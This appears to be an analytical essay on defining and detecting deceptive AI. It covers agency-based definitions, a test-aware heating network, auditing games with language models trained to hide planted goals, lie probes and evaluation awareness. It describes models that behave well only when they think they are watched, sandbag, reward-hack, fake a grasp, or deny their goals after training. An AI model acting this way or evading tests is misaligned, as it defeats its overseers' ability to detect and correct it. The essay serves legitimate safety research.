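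The survey still relies partly on intention. To separate deception from errors that happen to benefit a model, it looks for signals that become more likely as they become more useful to the sender, that recur in similar contexts, and that change the receiver's behaviour. The first criterion is very close to Ward and colleagues' test of whether a model would behave differently if the benefit no longer depended on its behaviour. They also define intention by behaviour, so the objection that language models may not have mental states doesn't apply. A stronger objection is that the test is hard to carry out, because an observer must convince the model that an outcome is guaranteed.

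Some researchers have kept intention but defined it differently. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the model itself considers false, and proposes separate mathematical measures of the intention and the behaviour. Starace and colleagues count an outcome as intentional if it is the reason for the structure of a program's design. This works for a game character that someone built to mislead players, but not for the cases that Starace and colleagues find most worrying, in which models misled people although nobody had designed them to.

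The survey's definition drops intention but still compares the receiver's belief with the sender's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that a language model's beliefs are hard to establish because a change in the prompt can easily alter them, and because models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that makes a false statement may therefore be lying, or playing a character for whom the statement is true. Masters and Sardina's definition avoids this difficulty because it never refers to the convoy's beliefs, but it has to take the convoy's real goal as given.

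## Whether a definition of agency is enough to identify a deceptive agent

Masters and Sardina's observer could classify every step of the convoy's route if she knew its real destination. A good enough definition of agency might let her work out that destination. If an engineer could compute a system's goal from its policy, she could compare that goal with the one the system appears to have and treat any difference as a sign of deception.

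Parts of this idea have been published. *Defining agents*, a wiki page on open research problems, suggests that a formal criterion for agency could show whether an AI system is or contains an agent, and that finding the agent would probably involve finding where it represents its values. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* calls monitoring for goals that might otherwise go undetected a key aim of alignment research, but expresses doubt that current definitions make this possible. No published work seems to turn the idea into a definition of deception, so the version below is a reconstruction.

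### From agency to deception

Suppose a function $G$ takes a complete policy $\pi$ and returns the system's goal. One could build $G$ from Kosoy's measure $g$ by returning the goal for which the measure is highest. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result doesn't rule this out, as long as we assume that the system is competent. Let $E$ be the set of histories that inspectors observe, and let $\hat G(\pi_E)$ be the goal that best explains what the system does in them. The reconstruction is then

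$$\pi \text{ is deceptive} \iff G(\pi)\neq\hat G(\pi_E).$$

The temperature network that holds 20 degrees in front of inspectors might hold 12 in an empty building. $\hat G$ would then return "20 degrees". $G$ also takes the empty building into account, so it would return something else, perhaps "as many hours as possible at 12 degrees". This definition is attractive because it needs no theory of belief, intention or honesty, and it would apply to a network whose internal workings nobody understands.

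But it also applies to an ordinary heating system. Many owners want 20 degrees when someone is in the building and 12 when it is empty, to save fuel. An inspector who takes readings only while she is in the building will see a steady 20 degrees from a network with this goal, just as she does from the deceptive one.

The two networks hold 20 degrees for different reasons. If both learned that inspectors could no longer replace them, the deceptive network would let the temperature fall to 12 in front of an inspector, and the fuel-saving network would not. Their complete policies therefore differ, but only in histories in which they learn this. The reconstruction does not distinguish between them, because in both cases the goal is something other than "20 degrees".

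### Wrong goals, secrets and lookup tables

A network can also acquire a goal that nobody intended without trying to mislead anyone. For example, the CoinRun agent was trained on levels that ended with the coin, and it learned to run to the end of the level regardless of the coin. Someone who had watched only the training levels would have concluded that it was after the coin, and the reconstruction counts the agent as deceptive for this reason alone. But the game contains no observers, so nothing the agent does can be an attempt to influence one.

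*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. A model may respond to signs of a test incidentally, because it has overfitted to peculiarities of its tests, or strategically, to satisfy different objectives in different contexts. Both look the same within the tests. An experimenter who can go beyond the tests might tell them apart by changing the consequences of failing. A model that has only overfitted should behave as before, since it was never responding to those consequences.

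The reconstruction also wrongly classifies keeping a secret as deception, because it treats the observer's best explanation as her belief. Suppose the convoy announces that its destination is confidential and then drives north. The observer knows that slightly more visitors stay at the West Hotel, so she gives it a probability of 0.55. The West Hotel is therefore her best explanation of the route, but the convoy is going to the East Hotel. She still has no false belief, because she knows how uncertain she is. If she needs to be nearly sure before she acts, she will do nothing.

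A system can also mislead people when there is hardly any agent to find. The following table is a complete policy for the heater:

| Temperature | Inspector present | Building empty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12 degrees | On | On |
| 12 to 20 degrees | On | Off |
| Above 20 degrees | Off | Off |

These six entries would mislead an inspector as effectively as the most sophisticated network could. Yet Kosoy's measure cannot exceed the length of the rule, perhaps 40 bits, so any threshold that excluded a thermostat would probably exclude this table too. The table also contains no plans or values, so it would not meet a structural definition. An engineer who searched the building for agents with hidden goals would find none, but the inspector would still be wrong about how the building is heated when it is empty.

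Whether anyone has deceived the inspector depends on where the table came from. If a builder wrote it to pass inspections, he is the deceiver and the table is his instrument. If it came from a training process that rewarded passing inspections, perhaps nobody intended the result. *Framings of Deceptive Alignment* describes a real example, in which researchers used human feedback to train a robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand moved between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be holding the ball. A policy that just repeats whatever people have rewarded could do this without containing any information about what those people believed.

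The reconstruction can also fail in the opposite direction. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* imagines an AI system that earns reward whenever a bank balance goes up, and that learns to trick strangers into sending it money by emailing them lies. The developers chose the reward and can watch the balance, so they may be right about the system's goal, and applying the reconstruction to what they observe reveals no deception. Applying it to what the victims observe does reveal deception, because an email that seems to come from their bank suggests a very different goal. Whether a system is deceptive therefore depends on the audience, and a property of the policy alone can't capture that. Many lies also have nothing to do with the liar's goal. In the war game, both sides knew what the defender wanted, and the deception was about the defender's strength.

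### A deceiver that never gets its chance

Suppose inspectors move into the building permanently. The network would hold 12 degrees if they left, but they never do, so it holds 20 until it is scrapped, and its lifetime record is identical to an honest network's.

This network seems to have deceived the inspectors, and it meets the three conditions proposed by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli if we treat its goal as a fact that only the network can observe. It holds the temperature at 20 degrees so that the inspectors will not replace it. They keep it because they falsely believe that 20 degrees is its goal, and would replace it if they knew otherwise. The network does not share this belief, at least by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's behavioural test, since it would act the same way in front of inspectors whatever its goal was. The reconstruction also gives the right answer, but only if we know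 what the network would have done in an empty building.

Starace and colleagues restate a theorem from the same theory, according to which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its action actually causes it. If no inspector had ever visited, the network might have been ready to fool one, but it would not have influenced any decision and so would not have deceived anyone yet.

### Adding belief and intention

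A definition of deception about goals therefore needs to apply Ward and colleagues' conditions on belief and intention to the observer's belief about the agent's goal. It must also add the condition that the agent intends to influence the observer's decision through her false belief.

Requiring belief excludes the convoy with a confidential destination. Requiring intention excludes the CoinRun agent, the fuel-saving network, and, unless we include its maker, the table of six entries. The addition also excludes the shopkeeper who took advantage of an old weather forecast.

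Other researchers have included similar conditions. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, defines deceptive alignment as having misaligned goals and using strategic deception to achieve them. Such a system acts as its designers want when it perceives close oversight, because it understands that they could otherwise retrain it or restrict its access to resources. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) measure degrees of deception based on the deceiver's beliefs as well as its actions and utility.

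Ward and colleagues' tests for belief and intention are behavioural, so a definition that adds these conditions can still be behavioural. Someone who knew the complete policies of both the agent and the observer, the agent's utility function and the causal model connecting them could check every condition. A definition of agency would supply the utility function, which is a substantial part of what is needed, but not the policies or the causal model. Nobody has a complete description of what a large network would do in every circumstance.

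### What a thousand clean tests show

In practice, an inspector sees a sample of a network's behaviour. Suppose she watches 1,000 test episodes, and the network holds 20 degrees in all of them. She wants to compare two hypotheses:

- honest: the network pursues 20 degrees
- hidden: the network pursues 20 degrees when watched, and otherwise 12

The tests change the odds between the two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio, the probability of the record under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

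The network can detect that she is watching, so both hypotheses predict the same behaviour. If a clean episode has a probability of 0.99 under each hypothesis, the full record of 1,000 clean episodes has a probability of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, under each. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, however many episodes she watches.

Only the prior can separate the hypotheses, because testing does not change their relative odds. If the hidden goal takes $k$ more bits to describe, a prior based on description complexity favours the honest network by $2^k$ to 1. The probability of a hidden goal is then about 0.1% if $k=10$ (odds of 1,024 to 1), but 11% if $k=3$ (odds of 8 to 1).

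The value of $k$ is also debatable, because it depends on how the deceptive agent is described. A description with separate clauses for the second goal and for recognising inspectors may well be longer. But "12 degrees" takes no more bits than "20 degrees", and a capable network probably needs a world model that includes inspectors anyway. A planner with this world model and the single goal "12 degrees for as long as possible" would behave well in front of inspectors without a clause telling it to. If the agent is described this way, $k$ could be close to zero. A better prior would reflect which networks training tends to produce, but no existing theory can predict that.

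The tests become informative if the network sometimes fails to recognise one. Suppose that when this happens, it lets the temperature fall towards 12. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table assumes that neither network makes any other mistakes.

| Share of tests the network fails to recognise | Chance that a network with a hidden goal passes all 1,000 | Likelihood ratio in favour of the honest network |
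|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 23,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 to 1 |
| None | 1 | 1 to 1 |

A thousand clean tests are therefore either very strong evidence or almost none, depending on how well the network recognises tests.

### Knowing a policy and sampling it

*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, a forum post, recommends first defining goal-directedness in terms of a system's complete behaviour, whether or not anyone could compute it. This removes the need to guess what the system will do from a limited sample. Researchers would then study the system's internal structure to find a practical way to calculate or approximate how goal-directed it is.

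Even a complete record of a system's behaviour may not identify a single goal. The post proposes several quantities, including how often a system reaches a goal across many environments, corrected for how easy the goal is to reach. If one goal scores roughly twice as high as the next, the post suggests treating it as the system's goal. Leaving aside this correction, suppose inspectors are present in three quarters of the temperature network's environments. Then "20 degrees" scores 0.75, "12 degrees" scores 0.25, and "20 degrees with an inspector, otherwise 12" scores 1. The highest score is less than twice the second highest, so by this standard the network has no clear goal.

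A reader objected that the post's formulas are proxies for intuitive ideas and would stop working once someone optimised for them. The post's author came to agree. The objection would also apply to developers who trained networks to score well on a test for hidden goals, because they would be optimising for such a proxy.

Engineers who have a network's weights have its complete policy in one sense, since they can compute its response to any input. But they can't examine every response. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so even a trillion tests would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

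A network has no information except its inputs and memory, so it can't treat a test differently from real use if these are the same in both. Engineers can exploit this by replaying real conversations as tests. This works best for short exchanges, where a recording contains everything the network received. It is much harder for a system that works for weeks and checks its results against the world, and it fails completely if the system waits for something the engineers can't produce, such as a message with a digital signature they can't forge.

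Santos-Grueiro formalises the general problem. A test procedure $E$ can reach only a finite set of histories. The system's policy is $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$, where $\theta$ represents what the system is really like. The policy may depend on the history $h$ and on a signal $z$, such as the style of the prompts or how noisy the conversation is. The system counts as aware of evaluation if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries any information about $E$, however unreliable. Two hypotheses $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are indistinguishable under $E$ if they give every possible test record the same probability. Santos-Grueiro proves that, if policies are flexible enough to use such signals, good behaviour in the tests identifies only a set of indistinguishable hypotheses, and under some of them the system behaves badly elsewhere.

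Any finite test leaves some histories unexamined, so many policies will agree on the tested histories and differ on the others. This would be true even if no system could recognise a test. If a system can recognise one, the problem is worse, because the unexamined histories can be the ones that occur in real use. With a system that can't, an engineer can at least hope that her tests resemble the situations it will meet.

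Santos-Grueiro also built an example from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. After ordinary supervised training, the model complied perfectly when explicit signals showed that it was being evaluated, but behaved differently when the prompts only implied this. This shows that such policies are easy to produce deliberately. It doesn't show how often they arise by accident, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that it does.

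### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers can test how well auditors detect hidden goals by training a model to have one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective involving reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way people score a model. They then trained it to conceal this objective and asked four teams of auditors to discover it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded.

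This result is encouraging, but it concerns a single model, and auditors can't repeat the game once they have learned the answer. They also know that there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another study, by Jordan Taylor and others, in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed in tests.

*AuditBench* uses 56 models and replaces the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. The behaviours include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, secretly trying to make users emotionally attached to the model, and giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained each model not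 to confess, using one of two methods, which gives $14\times2\times2=56$ models.

The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each target model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of target model and tool had 16 runs.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
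|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many varied requests for the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many varied openings that the target's answers had to begin with | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and changes to the target's activations intended to make it honest | 22.3% |

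In the three most successful set-ups, another AI model generated the inputs. When the investigator had to write its own texts and openings, it did no better than with chat alone. Honesty steering may have hurt the results because the altered models' outputs often described faults the models didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

The investigator did well when a behaviour showed up in ordinary conversation, finding a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone. The model that praised only Anthropic researchers is much more like the network that behaves differently for inspectors, since an auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic sees nothing unusual. Chat alone rarely revealed this behaviour, and tools that examined or changed the model's activations didn't help. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they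 worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to test how the model treated people from different companies, and it then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

A tool can help an auditor by showing her which situations to sample, even if it doesn't reveal the goal directly. Finding the right hypothesis is often the hardest step. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A tool detected internal features for the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

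How the models were trained mattered as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had been trained on demonstrations and then penalized for confessing. For the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even these results depended on lenient scoring, which counted one correct guess out of ten as a success.

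It isn't clear that any of these models deceives in the stricter sense. Many of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, are habits that need not serve a goal. The models often confessed before the researchers trained them not to, which Sheshadri and colleagues take as a sign that the models are aware of their behaviour. But after training that penalised confessions, a model may deny the behaviour out of habit rather than to influence the auditor. To test for intention, one would have to convince the model that a confession would have no consequences and see whether it still denied the behaviour.

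### Detecting lies about a goal

*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests methods for detecting when eight other models lie about their hidden goals. It compares each model's false denials of its own goal with its honest answers about goals it doesn't have. When set to raise a false alarm on 2% of honest answers, three detection methods caught a median of 43%, 40% and 39% of the lies.

A method that catches 40% of lies with 2% false alarms multiplies the odds of a lie by 20 whenever it flags an answer. A flag is therefore real evidence, unlike another clean test from a network that detects it is being watched. If the odds against a hidden goal were 1,024 to 1, one flagged denial of having such a goal would reduce them to about 51 to 1. An unflagged denial is much weaker evidence of honesty, because it only multiplies the odds of a lie by $0.60/0.98$, or about 0.61. Repeated denials from the same network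 might all escape detection for the same reason, so an auditor can't just multiply these factors.

One of the eight models pursues a goal when it serves users on an enterprise plan, but not when it serves users on a free plan. For enterprise users, a probe separated the model's lies about its goal from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. (AUROC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance.) For free users, the probe still distinguished denials of the same goal from other answers, with an AUROC of 0.745, even though the model wasn't pursuing that goal.

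The probe may therefore respond partly to the topic of the goal and not just to lying. Alternatively, the denials to free users may also be misleading. A model that tells a free user "I have no such goal" is right about the current conversation but wrong about its policy as a whole. Scoring the probe's answer therefore requires first deciding which of the two the question is about.

Planted goals may also be easier or harder to find than goals that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their training changed the models in narrow ways, which may leave unusually clear traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that before researchers use such a model to test detection methods, they should check that it reliably shows the planted behaviour, keeps the original model's general abilities, and still produces natural outputs and activations. According to the paper's survey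 of earlier work, Marks and colleagues reported how often their model showed the behaviour, but none of the other checks.

### Whether models recognise tests

How much a clean test record shows about a language model depends on how well the model can tell tests from real use, which is an empirical question. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) calls this ability evaluation awareness and describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models had to identify which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from evaluations. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model was still worse than a simple human baseline.

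We can estimate what these figures would mean for a cautious deceiver if we assume that the model scores every episode by how much it looks like a test, and that the scores of tests and of real episodes form two bell curves of equal width. We also assume that the model acts on its hidden goal only in the 5% of real episodes that look least like tests.

| AUROC | Tests that look equally safe to the model | Likelihood ratio after 1,000 clean tests |
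|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | About 1 in 730 | 4 to 1 for an honest model |
| 0.95 | About 1 in 28,000 | 1.04 to 1 for an honest model |

A modest ability to recognise tests is therefore enough to make 1,000 clean tests nearly uninformative, provided the model acts in only 5% of real episodes. If it acted in half of them, it would also act in about 9% of tests at the lower AUROC, and the tests would expose it very quickly.

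Models also carry internal information about whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models and separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all of them, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as with the maps in the maze study, or pick up superficial differences between the two sets of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, separately asks whether apparent awareness is just a response to the format. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

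A model can also recognise a test without acting on it, and the evidence on how often recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. It also describes a study in which models' explicit remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. However, *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments on covert actions in which models reasoned explicitly about being in a test. This reasoning could make covert actions rarer, and removing it could make them more common. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the reasoning itself. So at least some models sometimes behave better because they think someone is testing them, even if most models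 in most tests do not.

Developers have started to monitor how often models state that they are in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a language model, did so in evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were consistent, except in an evaluation of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). The check is sensible, and its result suggests that most of the evaluations did not look unusually artificial to the model.

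As the report acknowledges, the check covers only what a model writes down. *EvalDetectBench* notes that models that answer without first reasoning in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly show that they are unaware of them. Equal rates could also mean that a model suspects a test everywhere. If such a model had a hidden goal, it would behave well in real use too, like the network whose inspectors never leave, but only until something convinced it that nobody was watching.
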